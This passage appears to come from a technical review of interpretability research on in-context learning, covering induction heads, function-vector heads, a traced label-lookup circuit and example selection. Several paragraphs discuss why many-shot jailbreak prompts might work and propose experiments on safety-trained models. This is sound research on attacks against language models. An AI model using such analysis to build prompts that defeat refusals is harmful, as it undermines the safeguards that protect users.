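This correlation can mislead an ablation study. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 heads, so a function-vector head at the 93rd percentile for induction would rank about 72nd among induction heads. Someone who removes the top 10% of induction heads, about 102 of them, would also remove this one and may attribute the whole drop in performance to induction. Yin and Steinhardt saw signs of this. As they removed more heads, the damage from removing induction heads became more similar to the damage from removing function-vector heads.

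They therefore repeated the ablations, this time sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads when removing induction heads, and vice versa. They tested 19 tasks with ten demonstrations each. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still hurt it badly. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

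The result was the opposite on the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, the late-token advantage. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this advantage more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank as models grew. Much of the disagreement between the early and later work therefore comes from using "in-context learning" to refer to two different things.

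The selection criteria favour function-vector heads in this comparison. Those heads are selected because their output improves few-shot answers, while induction heads are selected by where they attend in random text. Yin and Steinhardt scored the heads on some tasks and tested them on others, which prevents direct leakage, but they still chose the function-vector heads using a measure very close to the outcome.

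Overlap also may not explain the losses that Crosbie and Shutova found after removing only about ten heads. If Llama-3-8B resembles the other models, only one or two of those would be top function-vector heads, though even one or two could matter. The tasks may explain more of the losses. A model has to get arbitrary labels like "Foo" from the prompt, but once it knows that the task is to give a word's opposite, it can use what it learned in training. Repeating the "Foo" and "Bar" experiments with the exclusion rule would help decide between these explanations.

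Literal copying may still explain how few-shot learning begins. Yin and Steinhardt examined Pythia models at different points in training. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, when few-shot accuracy also began to rise. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000. Many of these later heads started with high induction scores that then declined, and no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism, but they didn't test this by blocking induction heads during training.

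### Dependence on how the model was built

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exclusion test on three models of about three billion parameters and found the same division. Removing function-vector heads reduced few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads reduced the late-token advantage more.

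The three models were trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order but were built differently. One was an ordinary transformer. Another started with four layers and grew by duplicating blocks of layers during training. The third passed its input through the same block of eight layers twice. When Kapl and colleagues removed larger shares of the induction heads, few-shot performance fell more in the second and third models than in the ordinary one. The task and training data therefore don't fully determine how much a model relies on induction heads, and a result from one architecture may not carry over to another.

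With 9% of heads removed, the damage from losing function-vector heads levelled off early in the 4,096-token context, but the damage from losing induction heads kept growing and eventually became larger in the grown and looped models. Tests with ten demonstrations might therefore understate the role of induction heads in a jailbreak prompt with hundreds. This is uncertain because the experiment measured next-token prediction on web text.

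### Copying without the best copying heads

Even literal copying can continue after the heads that do it best are removed. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, gave models 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat, and measured how much the loss fell on the repeat. In GPT-2, the loss fell from 12.61 nats to 0.21. Wang then removed each model's five strongest induction heads, and separately a much larger "community" of heads. Wang identified the community from the model's weights alone, by grouping heads that write to the parts of the residual stream that others in the group read.

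The table shows the share of the repetition gain that each removal destroyed. There are as many random heads as heads in the community, and all of the random heads come from outside it.

| Model | Five induction heads | Whole community | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.8% | 94.7% (30 heads) | 2.4% |
| GPT-2-medium | 4.7% | 93.4% (47 heads) | 2.0% |
| GPT-2-large | 3.6% | 108.5% (184 heads) | 23.9% |
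| GPT-Neo-125M | 63.7% | 101.3% (32 heads) | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160m | 60.0% | 86.2% (25 heads) | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 41.3% | 97.1% (443 heads) | 2.9% |

A figure above 100% means the repeated block became harder to predict than the first. We can conclude little from the GPT-Neo row because removing random heads also destroyed most of the gain.

Removing GPT-2-medium's five best induction heads had little effect, and the breakdown for GPT-2 suggests why. Removing the main previous-token head alone cut the gain by 1.9%, and removing 24 lesser members of the community cut it by 13.5%. Removing all 25 together cut it by 72.9%, even with the five induction heads still in place. The parts can evidently compensate for one another's removal, like the backup heads that Heimersheim and Nanda describe.

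This is also a reason to be cautious about the exclusion test. The function-vector heads it spares rank fairly high for induction, so some may be able to take over the copying.

Copying depends on more than attention heads. In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) switched off the top induction head in each of eight small models and compared the effect on a copying task with that of 24 random heads. The effect was clear in OPT-125m, Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m, but weak in the GPT-2 family. Switching off the MLP in the same layer did about as much damage or more. In Pythia-70m, for example, the copying score fell by 2.16 without the MLP and by 1.41 without the head. But an MLP is a much larger part of a model than one head, and setting its output to zero can cause general damage. The result therefore shows that copying needs the rest of the layer to work, but it doesn't show that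 the MLP finds the match.

### Matching on roles instead of words

Function-vector heads may themselves be doing a kind of retrieval. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied how Llama3-70B completes patterns made of arbitrary tokens, such as this one:

```
lamp ^ river ^ lamp
stone ^ chair ^ stone
cloud ^ pencil ^
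```

The right answer is "cloud", and with two demonstrations the model was correct 95% of the time on such problems. Literal induction can't produce this answer, because the prompt ends in a caret and no earlier caret comes before "cloud". Yang and colleagues propose that the model does it in three steps:

1. Heads in early layers represent each word by its role in the line. "Lamp" and "stone" both get role A, because each appears first and third.
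2. In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads look back at the last item of each complete line and predict that role A comes next.
3. Later heads find the word with role A in the current line, "cloud", and copy it.

They tested this by patching between prompts in which the same word had different roles. For example, "lamp" ends both "lamp ^ river ^ lamp" and "river ^ lamp ^ lamp", but the first prompt has the pattern ABA and the second has ABB. Moving the outputs of the relevant heads from one prompt to the other pushed the model towards the answer that fitted the other pattern. Removing the heads with the largest effects quickly brought the probability of the right answer to zero.

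The symbolic induction scores correlated only weakly with the usual induction score (0.13) but strongly with the function-vector score (0.82). Yang and colleagues conclude that symbolic induction heads and function-vector heads are essentially the same. If so, the exclusion results are evidence against matching on identical tokens, but not against matching on something more abstract, such as the class-keyed lookup that Gao and Gao describe. However, the correlation comes from one model and one kind of puzzle, so it doesn't show that a function vector for opposites arises in the same way.

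### Choosing the replacement and the control

Replacing a head's output with an average disrupts the model less than replacing it with zeros, but the average depends on the text used to compute it. Wang computed averages from the same kind of text as the test. Crosbie and Shutova computed theirs from ordinary English sentences and used them in prompts made of letter sequences. This would most distort the heads whose output differs most between the two kinds of text. Induction heads may well be among them, which could have exaggerated their importance. Yin and Steinhardt checked for such effects by using zeros and the outputs of other heads as replacements, and their findings held.

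The choice of control can also change the conclusion. In Pythia-2.8B, the community that Wang removed was so large that a control group from the same layers had to reuse 222 of its 443 heads. Removing that control group destroyed 90.5% of the repetition gain, which makes the community look unremarkable. Removing controls from outside the community destroyed only 2.9%. Yang and colleagues compared their heads with the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, a more favourable choice because those heads were the least likely to matter.

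Removing random heads isn't a neutral comparison either. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) gave models 500 common words in random order, then repeated one from the middle. They measured the probability the models assigned to the word that had followed it the first time. Removing 100 random heads raised this probability in every model they tested except the base version of Gemma, so some heads may normally suppress copying.

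### Where literal copying still explains the result

The same study found evidence of literal copying on tasks that call for it. Five of the eight model versions clearly favoured the word that had followed the repeated word earlier, and removing 100 induction heads greatly reduced this preference. Bajaj and colleagues also showed Llama and Qwen models 14-letter lists, each followed by an exact copy, and asked them to copy a new list. Removing induction heads hurt performance more than removing random heads.

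Literal copying explains in-context learning well when the answer is a token that followed the same token earlier in the prompt, as with recurring names and repeated lists. It does not explain few-shot learning in general, because removing induction heads from larger models can have little effect on few-shot accuracy as long as the main function-vector heads remain. The function-vector account predicted this result better, although the way researchers select those heads made its success more likely.

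Literal copying could still contribute to jailbreaks in which every answer in the prompt opens with the same words, but none of these ablations used harmful demonstrations. A direct test would be to remove the induction heads from a safety-trained model and give it such a prompt.

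## A lookup circuit traced from examples to answer

Removing heads shows which ones a model depends on, but not what each head passes to the next. Gao and Gao tried to trace the whole path from the demonstrations to the answer, using prompts like the "foo" and "bar" one above. Their account, a version of class-keyed lookup, is the most complete retrieval account so far.

### One prompt from start to finish

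On prompts like the "foo" and "bar" one, which ends with an unlabelled complaint, Qwen3-4B works roughly as follows:

1. In layers 1 to 9, sixteen heads look from each label back to earlier copies of the same label. The second "bar" and the second "foo" each find one, so their positions now carry a mark that the label has appeared before.
2. In layers 10 to 23, about twenty writer heads look from each label back to the sentence before it and add the sentence's class to the label's residual stream. Each "bar" position now holds both "bar" and "complaint".
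3. At the last arrow, heads in layers 20 to 23 pool the repeat marks into a single signal. Two heads in layers 22 and 23 write down the class of the query, which is also "complaint".
4. From layer 21 upwards, about ninety reader heads compare the query's class with the class stored at each label. They attend more to the two "bar" positions than to the "foo" ones, and copy "bar" to the last arrow.
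5. Part of what the readers copied goes straight into the logits, and later heads and MLPs relay the rest.

About two dozen other heads push against whichever label came last, which matters when the order of the demonstrations changes.

### Telling the stored class from the stored label

In this account, a label position works like an index entry that the model looks up by class to retrieve the label. Attention heads match queries against keys and copy values, so the class should be in the keys and the label in the values.

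Gao and Gao tested this with two changed versions of the prompt. One swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout, which reverses the right answer. The other replaced one demonstration's sentence with a sentence of the opposite class but kept its label, so that "foo" might now follow a complaint. Each time, they moved only the keys or only the values at the label positions from the changed prompt into a run on the original. The table shows the change in margin in Qwen3-4B, with the keys and values taken from the eight readers that separate the classes most sharply.

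| Change to the prompt | Whole change | Readers' values only | Readers' keys only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels exchanged throughout | −7.18 | −2.16 | +0.56 |
| One sentence replaced, opposite class | −2.87 | +0.10 | −0.55 |

Exchanging the labels acts through the values, and changing the sentence acts through the keys. Eight readers out of ninety carry only part of either effect. Across all of layers 21 to 29, the values carried 86% of the effect of exchanging the labels. Gao and Gao also attribute 2.35 of the 2.87 nats from the changed sentence to the keys in those layers, but their appendix lists that figure as keys and values together. The comparison in the table is therefore clearer evidence.

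The readers' values hardly mattered, which favours lookup over a simple task summary. If each label position stored a finished statement such as "complaints are bar", and later heads only added these statements up, changing a sentence would change the values that those heads copy.

It's less clear that the match depends only on class. Replacing a demonstration's sentence with another of the same class and length changed the margin by only 0.08 nats on average, which Gao and Gao take as a sign that nothing about the sentence except its class affects the answer. But a random replacement is as likely to be closer to the query as further from it, so even if demonstrations were weighted by their similarity to the query, the changes could average out to nearly zero. A better test would use a replacement of the same class that closely resembles the query.

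They also warn against relying on one of their own results. When they moved both the keys and the values of the label positions at every layer, they reproduced the label exchange exactly. As a reviewer pointed out, this has to happen in any transformer, even an untrained one, because the two prompts differ only at those positions. Only the tests restricted to certain layers, or to keys or values alone, provide evidence about the model.

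The account also implies a limit on what a model can learn from examples, because the writers can store only classes that the model already represents. Qwen never learned rules based on a word's third letter, or on whether some property of the word was odd or even, no matter how many demonstrations the prompt contained. Gao and Gao couldn't find these classes in its activations at the arrow with a linear test. When they wrote the class into the label positions and the query by hand, accuracy on odd-or-even prompts rose from 50% to 71%, so the later steps can use a class once it is supplied.

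Gao and Gao found no step that resembles gradient descent. This is weaker evidence against gradient descent than it seems, because in the earlier linear example, one step of gradient descent from zero gave the same answer as a vote.

### How much attention the matching labels get

Because a reader is an ordinary attention head, softmax implies a formula for m, the share of its attention that goes to matching labels:

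```
m = n e^L / ( n e^L + (N − n) + rest + e^Lsink )
```

N is the number of labels in the prompt, and n is the number that match the query's class. L is the score of a matching label. Non-matching labels score zero, so each adds 1 to the denominator. Lsink is the score of the first token, which researchers call an attention sink because heads leave unused attention there. "Rest" covers all other tokens.

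Suppose L is 2, so that e^L is 7.39, and the rest and the sink add up to 20. With six matches among twelve labels, the matches contribute 44.3 and the denominator is 44.3 + 6 + 20 = 70.3, so m is 0.63. With nine matches among eighteen, m rises to 0.70. With one match among two, m is 0.26.

The formula is true by definition if the scores are as described, so the empirical claim is that a head's constants stay the same when the prompt changes. Gao and Gao fitted them on prompts with twelve demonstrations and two, three, four or six classes, which gives six, four, three or two matches. The fit came within 0.1 of the measured share for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen and 124 of 125 in Llama-3.2-3B. This is a fairly easy test, since many of these heads put only a few hundredths of their attention on the matching labels, so the fit could hardly miss by more than 0.1. The formula also has two adjustable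 quantities to fit four kinds of prompt, because the rest and the sink enter only as a sum.

Predicting new prompts is harder. The formula did well with one label per class, but with eighteen demonstrations its median error was about twice the limit Gao and Gao had set.

The attention patterns show what went wrong. One reader in layer 29 gave 0.18 of its attention to the matching labels when there were six and 0.19 when there were nine, so each label's average share fell from 0.030 to 0.021. The first token's share also hardly changed, staying at 0.34–0.36 for the sharpest readers in Qwen and 0.42–0.45 for those in Llama at both prompt lengths. Gao and Gao describe the attention given to matching labels as a fixed budget split among them, but they can't explain why it is fixed.

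If the sink's share is a constant s and the other tokens get little attention, the formula becomes:

```
m = (1 − s) × n e^L / ( n e^L + (N − n) )
```

This version depends only on the proportion of matching labels, not their number. With L at 2 and s at 0.35, it gives 0.57 for both six matches among twelve labels and nine among eighteen. Gao and Gao didn't fit this version, but it agrees with what the reader in layer 29 did.

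On a lookup account, many-shot jailbreaking might work better with longer prompts because the extra demonstrations draw attention away from the first token. If the first token's share of attention also stays fixed on much longer prompts, that explanation fails, and the extra harmful compliance would have to come from something else, such as a stronger signal at each position.

### A signal that opens the lookup

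Gao and Gao point out that a model that always looked for a label to copy would make mistakes in ordinary text, which rarely contains demonstrations. Qwen retrieves the right label only about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60–80% with two, and 96% with six. The jump between one and two demonstrations led the researchers to look for a mechanism that turns label copying on.

Gao and Gao found a direction in the residual stream at the last arrow that indicates whether any label has appeared twice. The value along this direction was about +18 for prompts with repeated labels and about −21 for otherwise identical prompts in which every label was different. Removing the sixteen heads that detect repeats lowered the +18 to about zero, while removing sixteen random heads changed it by less than 1. The repeat-detecting heads therefore account for about half of the gap between the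 two kinds of prompts, and Gao and Gao don't know what produces the other half.

The switch works mainly through the attention sink, which is the first token. When no label repeated, the reader in layer 29 put 91% of its attention there and so copied almost nothing from the labels. When Gao and Gao added the repeat signal by hand, the first token's score relative to the matching labels fell by 3.65 nats in that reader and by 1.75 nats in another.

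Even the smaller change has a large effect in the formula. Suppose there are four different labels, two of which follow sentences of the query's class, and L is 2, the sink's term is 20 and everything else contributes zero. The matching labels then get 14.8 / (14.8 + 2 + 20), or 0.40, of the attention. Lowering the sink's score by 1.75 nats divides its term by 5.75, which raises the matching labels' share to 0.73.

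The signal also acts outside the readers. Gao and Gao added it to prompts without repeats, then removed it only from the query vectors of the twenty main readers. The improvement in the margin shrank by just a quarter to a third. The rest of the improvement came through parts of the model they haven't identified.

### How much of the answer the named heads reproduce

Even when the evidence for each part of a circuit is convincing, the circuit can leave out much of what produces the answer. To check for this, Gao and Gao kept the late MLPs and the heads they had named working at the last arrow, and replaced the output of every other head there. The label positions ran as normal, so this tests how the model reads the stored information, not how it stores it.

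The result depends heavily on which outputs are used as replacements. With average outputs from ordinary text, the named heads did no better than a random set of the same size, or than no heads at all, because such unusual values disrupt the later layers. Outputs from similar prompts worked better, but the first version of this test used prompts that contained the same sentences with a different pair of labels, so the replacements still carried the right pairing of class and position. With those replacements, 79 heads appeared to beat the intact model by 0.49 nats on one set of labels. After this flaw was corrected, they fell short of it by 0.28 nats.

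The table gives the margins from the corrected test in Qwen. The "quil" column covers rare invented words and the "foo" column covers familiar placeholder words.

| Heads left working at the last arrow | "quil" / "zorp" | "foo" / "bar" |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,152 | 1.14 | 0.55 |
| 79 named heads | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Random set of similar size | 0.16 | −0.10 |
| No heads | 0.19 | −0.14 |
| 189 named heads | 2.40 | 1.44 |

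The 79 heads keep 59% of the full model's margin for one pair of labels and about half for the other. The larger set adds 110 heads that Gao and Gao found in a later search using meaningful labels, and its margin is more than double the full model's. They call the circuit complete within the layers where the lookup happens, because the heads they left out there work against the right answer on balance. But a circuit with twice the model's margin doesn't reproduce the model's behaviour, because it leaves out some of what lowers that margin.

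No single reader is necessary. Removing twenty readers lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, while removing twenty random heads changed it by 0.02. Removing only the most important reader lowered it by 0.09. Gao and Gao explain that no head directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the answer, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads.

Strength isn't the whole reason, because amplifying a few readers did not make up for losing the others. Removing seventeen of the twenty main readers raised the loss on rare-word labels by 0.89 nats, and multiplying the output of the remaining three by four only reduced that increase to 0.46 nats. The other readers must carry information that those three lack. A related prediction, that removing the seven heads with the largest direct contributions would lower the margin by 0.3 to 0.5 nats, was also not confirmed. The margin fell by only 0.16 nats, with an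 interval that included zero.

Smaller models may do more of this work in a few heads. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) studied demonstrations that lead Pythia-1B, which has 128 heads, to a wrong label. Copying the outputs of four heads from a run with correct demonstrations into the misled run undid 87.6% of the effect, although no single head was necessary in this model either.

### Other models, and one trained from scratch

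Gao and Gao repeated the main tests in SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They counted a step as replicated if the same intervention moved the result in the same direction, with an interval that excluded zero and a control that showed no effect. They didn't require effects of the same size.

| Test | Qwen3-4B | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of changing a sentence's class that passes through twenty readers, rare-word labels | 60% | 105% | 45% |
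| Heads that write the query's class | Two carry 40% | Spread over many | Spread over many |
| Route after the readers | Partly through late layers | Partly through late layers | Straight to the logits |

The broad outline holds in all three models, but the switch varies more. When no label repeats, Llama still answers with a label on 67% of prompts, compared with 10% in Qwen. Removing the repeat-detecting heads turned off the lookup in Qwen, but in SmolLM3 and Llama it only moved the signal in the expected direction.

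Some of the agreement among the models is weak evidence for the account. Gao and Gao say that certain parts follow from how attention works. For example, a reader can use a class stored at a label only through that position's key. They also say that a fourth model without these parts would falsify the account. But if the architecture guarantees a part, finding it again is not much of a test. The agreement on the readers is better evidence, because training could have produced something else.

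Gao and Gao tested more clearly why the switch exists by training small models from scratch. The models had four layers and 3.4 million weights, and the labels changed with every prompt. When the demonstrations in the training data always predicted the answer, the models learned the lookup but no switch. They did equally well whether or not any label repeated, with margins of about 9 to 10 nats. Gao and Gao realised afterwards that their account implied this, because a model trained on such data never benefits from skipping the lookup.

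They then changed the training data so that looking up the answer failed whenever no label repeated. Four of five models learned this task, and all four developed a switch. Their margins were about 9 nats with repeated labels and 2 without. Pushing the activations along the repeat direction could turn the lookup both off and on in one model, only off in another, and only on in a third. In the fourth, it had little more effect than a random push. The switch was predicted in advance, but it was likely to appear because a model can't do well on this data unless it distinguishes the two kinds of prompt. The experiment shows that training can produce a switch for this reason, but it doesn't show that Qwen's training did.

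Saved checkpoints of OLMo-2, a family of openly documented models, show when the abilities appear. The models could already copy a repeated label at the earliest checkpoint. They later learned to hold back when no label repeats. Matching by class came last, after 630 billion tokens of training in the 7-billion-parameter model, and the 1-billion-parameter model never learned it.

### Earlier circuits through the label tokens

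The idea that label tokens hold the information from the demonstrations is older. In *Label Words are Anchors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) prevented label tokens in GPT2-XL and GPT-J from attending to the text before them. Doing this in the first five layers changed many answers, while doing it in the last five changed almost none. The models usually chose the label that got more attention from the last position in later layers.

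They also discarded the demonstrations and kept only the stored vectors for the labels and for formatting words such as "Review:". GPT-J's average accuracy on four tasks fell only from 56.8% to 55.6%. When they replaced the label vectors with those of other, randomly chosen words, the best of twenty selections reached 52.3%. The label vectors therefore hold most of what the model uses, but this doesn't show whether they hold a class to match against or a summary of the task. GPT2-XL and GPT-J were near chance when the labels were arbitrary letters, so Wang and colleagues tested that case on LLaMA-33B and found the same pattern.

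*Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (Cho, Kato and colleagues, 2024) proposes a sequence close to the one Gao and Gao describe. The model encodes each text at the token just before its label, merges that encoding into the label, and then retrieves the labels whose encodings resemble the query's. The researchers cut the connections for each step in Llama 3 8B and measured accuracy on six classification tasks with four demonstrations.

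| Connection removed in all layers | Change in accuracy (points) | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Text before the label → label | −3.4 | −0.2 |
| Labels → last position | −10.2 | −0.1 |
| All demonstrations left out | −17.9 | |

Cutting off the last position from the labels removed 10.2 of the 17.9 points gained from the demonstrations, so about 43% of the benefit reached the answer by some other route. Cho and colleagues suggest several such routes, including one in which the last position copies from the positions where the model had predicted earlier labels. They also use their circuit to explain recency bias and the limited harm from wrong labels, but other researchers had already reported both effects.

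Gao and Gao also identify the separation between keys and values, the heads that write, and the switch. Both studies still find other routes from the demonstrations to the answer. In Qwen, 40% of the effect of changing a sentence's class does not pass through the twenty main readers.

### Tasks where the label route is not enough

The label route works much less well for some other tasks. Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, tested Gemma-2 2B with only the connections this route needs, which run from each input to its output, from the outputs to the last position, and from the query to the last position. They replaced the information in every other connection with information from prompts made of random words. The model kept at least 85% of its normal accuracy on three tasks, but less than 60% on capitalising words and naming capital cities. Those two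 tasks also required information to pass from earlier demonstrations to later ones. Adding these connections brought accuracy back to at least 90% of normal with ten demonstrations.

Bakalova and colleagues also tested what information passes from the example outputs to the last position. They replaced it with information from other valid demonstrations of the same task, such as different countries and their capitals, and accuracy held up. The last position therefore received information about the task rather than a particular answer, as the function-vector account predicts. The model can then supply the capital of a new country from what it learned in training.

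*Task Schema and Binding* (Kim, 2025) proposes a similar division between recognising the type of task and remembering particular pairs, such as a person and a sport. Moving MLP outputs from late layers carried over the type of task, and moving the whole residual stream carried over a particular pair 62% of the time. The second result is weaker evidence about memory, because in one of the models Kim moved the stream after layer 22 of 24, when the stream may already have held the answer.

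Retrieval and function vectors can also be stages of one process. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, studied patterns like "lamp ^ river ^ lamp", which the previous section described. Gemma 2-2B solved 17% of them after one demonstration and 99% after ten. It used mostly the same heads throughout, but their effects grew up to eight times larger. With no demonstrations, adding a function vector raised accuracy on one pattern from 1% to 86%. When Wessel also switched off the heads that fetch the final word, accuracy fell to 13%. The vector supplied the rule, but the model still had to look up the word. In this task the word comes from the query line, so the demonstrations provide only the rule.

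### Distance from a jailbreak prompt

Gao and Gao's main account covers tasks with two classes, short sentences, labels that are nearly always a single token, and at most twelve demonstrations. The largest model they tested has eight billion parameters. None of their prompts involves dialogue or refusal.

A jailbreak prompt also presents a different choice. In the "foo" and "bar" prompt, both answers appear in the demonstrations, and the query's class determines which one is given. In a typical many-shot jailbreak, every demonstration shows compliance, so the readers have no second label to choose. The competing answer is a refusal that the model learned in post-training, and the lookup formula has no term for it. To extend the account, researchers would have to find out what the model stores at the start of each harmful answer and whether the readers match it by topic, by harmfulness or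 by the fact that the assistant is speaking.

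## Which examples are chosen and in what order

Researchers can also test the retrieval account without looking inside a model. If a model weights each demonstration by its similarity to the query, closer demonstrations should change its answers, and their order shouldn't matter. Closer demonstrations do help, but often for reasons other than retrieval by the model. Order also affects the answers, so similarity can't be the whole explanation.

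### Models and nearest-neighbour classifiers

Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026), in *The Alchemy of Thought*, compared three language models with two simple classifiers. For each query, they used sentence embeddings (vectors that represent the meaning of a text) to find the training set examples closest in meaning. The models received these examples as demonstrations, and the classifiers received them as training data. One classifier, nearest-neighbour, answers with the most common label among the examples. The other, logistic regression, learns a weight for each word and stands in for gradient descent.

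The table gives accuracy with ten examples.

| Dataset and task | Nearest neighbour | Logistic regression | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, 4 topics | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| News Category, 10 topics | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| AuTexTification, human or machine text | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Implicit Prompts, offensive or not | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
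| SST-2, positive or negative | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| SemEval-2019, 4 kinds of sentiment | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.59 |

Two classifiers can have the same accuracy but be right on different queries, so Narnoli and Surdeanu also used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement. Kappa is 1 if two classifiers always give the same answer and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. The next table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini on 50 queries from each dataset, and the share of the ten examples that a human annotator judged relevant to the query.

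| Dataset | Relevant examples | Agreement with nearest neighbour | Agreement with logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 79% | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| News Category | 66% | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| AuTexTification | 31% | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Implicit Prompts | 76% | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| SST-2 | 60% | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| SemEval-2019 | 21% | 0.30 | 0.46 |

Narnoli and Surdeanu conclude that in-context learning is closer to nearest neighbours than to gradient descent. Nearest neighbours' lead in average agreement is very small (0.49 against 0.48 in this table) and inconsistent. Llama agreed more on average with nearest neighbours when given ten examples (0.69 against 0.65), but more with logistic regression when given twenty (0.61 against 0.56). Samples of 50 queries are also noisy. GPT-4o-mini's agreement with nearest neighbours on News Category was 0.87 in the sample but 0.67 on all the test queries.

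Logistic regression was also at a disadvantage because it had to learn from word counts in ten short texts, whereas the search for neighbours used embeddings that represent meaning. Narnoli and Surdeanu acknowledge that a more flexible classifier trained by gradient descent might behave more like the models.

A bigger problem is that the nearest-neighbour classifier made no comparisons of its own. Its neighbours were exactly the ten examples in the prompt, which the researchers had already chosen for their similarity to the query, so it only reported their most common label. A model that counted labels without comparing anything to the query would agree with this classifier perfectly. A version that weighted closer examples more heavily had almost the same accuracy, so it wouldn't distinguish counting from comparing either. Because every prompt contained the closest examples available, the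 whole experiment also favours the retrieval reading.

Accurate classifiers also agree with each other whatever their methods. If the nearest-neighbour classifier and GPT-4o-mini made unrelated mistakes on News Category, spread evenly over ten equally common topics, their accuracies would produce a kappa of about 0.68, so the measured 0.67 is no evidence of a shared method. On AG News the same calculation gives 0.72, well below the 0.87 measured over the full test sample, so the two share many mistakes there. Those shared mistakes could come from a shared method or from ambiguous articles.

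### Answers the model already knows

The classifiers fall furthest behind on SST-2 and SemEval-2019. Narnoli and Surdeanu suggest that when the examples are barely relevant, a language model falls back on what it learned in training, which the classifiers can't do. Across the six datasets, relevance correlated with GPT-4o-mini's agreement with nearest neighbours (0.73 with ten examples). Six datasets is a small sample, though, and Narnoli and Surdeanu say they haven't established that relevance causes the agreement. They propose comparing good and bad examples on the same dataset.

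SST-2 doesn't fit the explanation well, because the annotator judged 60% of its examples relevant. SemEval-2019 fits better, since only 21% were relevant and the models beat nearest neighbours by 13 to 24 points. On AuTexTification, where 31% were relevant, the models had no advantage. The models probably learned a lot about sentiment in training and much less about telling human text from machine text. If so, the gap between the models and nearest neighbours depends on what the models learned in training as well as on the examples.

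The results with a single example support this. On SST-2, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.92 with either one or ten examples, and Qwen scored 0.94 with one and 0.93 with ten. The extra examples hardly changed these scores, so there is little improvement for a vote over the examples' labels to explain. Only Llama improved, from 0.80 to 0.90.

### What closer examples add

A fairer test of similarity compares close examples with random ones. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) did this with up to about two thousand demonstrations, using BM25, a standard search formula based on shared words, to find the close examples. The table shows the best accuracy, in percent, for the original Llama-2, which has a context window of about 4,000 tokens, and for a version that other researchers trained further to extend the window to 80,000.

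| Dataset | Labels | 4,000 tokens, random | 4,000 tokens, close | 80,000 tokens, random | 80,000 tokens, close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 6 | 82.3 | 90.8 | 90.0 | 94.3 |
| TREC-fine | 50 | 61.4 | 78.8 | 77.2 | 83.9 |
| NLU | 68 | 76.9 | 90.0 | 87.5 | 89.6 |
| Banking-77 | 77 | 56.4 | 93.2 | 88.1 | 94.0 |
| Clinic-150 | 151 | 60.9 | 87.6 | 89.3 | 93.8 |

Examples similar to the query help most when the prompt is short. On Banking-77, a dataset of questions to a bank, their advantage fell from 51.5 points with one example to 4.9 points with 1,500.

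A vote weighted by similarity predicts this, because a large random sample usually includes some close examples. But much of the advantage has a simpler explanation, which is that searching for similar questions gets the right label into the prompt with far fewer examples than random selection does. That would help under any of the accounts. If Banking-77's labels are equally common, one random example has a 1 in 77 chance of carrying the right label, ten include it 12% of the time, and 300 include it 98% of the time.

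Evidence from larger models supports the same conclusion. Bertsch and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B between 50 and 3,000 demonstrations from Clinic-150 and let them answer with any text. Accuracy levelled off early, while the number of answers that weren't valid labels kept falling. So some of the benefit of extra demonstrations came just from learning which labels exist.

Still, a model with 1,500 random demonstrations has to use the few relevant ones without being misled by the rest. Suppose each example's weight is e raised to the power of its similarity. One close example has the right label, and 1,000 unrelated examples, all with similarity 0, are spread evenly over 76 wrong labels. Each unrelated example has a weight of 1, so each wrong label gets a total weight of about 13. The right label gets the most weight if the close example's similarity is above 2.6, since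 e^2.6 is about 13. So a moderately sharp kernel is enough when there are many labels.

A result from Bertsch and colleagues is consistent with this. They used BM25 to choose examples that shared a meaningful word with the query, and when those ran out, they filled the prompt with random ones. Accuracy still rose slightly as they added random examples, so these at least didn't cancel the benefit of the close matches.

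Their strongest evidence comes from changing the attention pattern. They reasoned that if the model mainly selects relevant demonstrations, the demonstrations shouldn't need to attend to one another across long distances. They let each demonstration attend only to nearby ones, while the query could still attend to all of them, and performance stayed nearly the same. This result counts against accounts in which distant demonstrations build on one another, such as several steps of gradient descent over the whole set. It is compatible with a Bayesian account in which each demonstration contributes its own evidence, and with a function vector that averages information from all of them.

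The kernel account of Han and colleagues gives a more specific reason why close examples help. Every kernel has a bandwidth, the distance over which examples still count. Selecting close examples works much like narrowing the bandwidth, which reduces the error from averaging over inputs unlike the query. Han and colleagues also derive the advice that examples should represent the range of possible inputs. The two recommendations can conflict when the prompt has room for only a few examples, and the theory doesn't show how to balance them.

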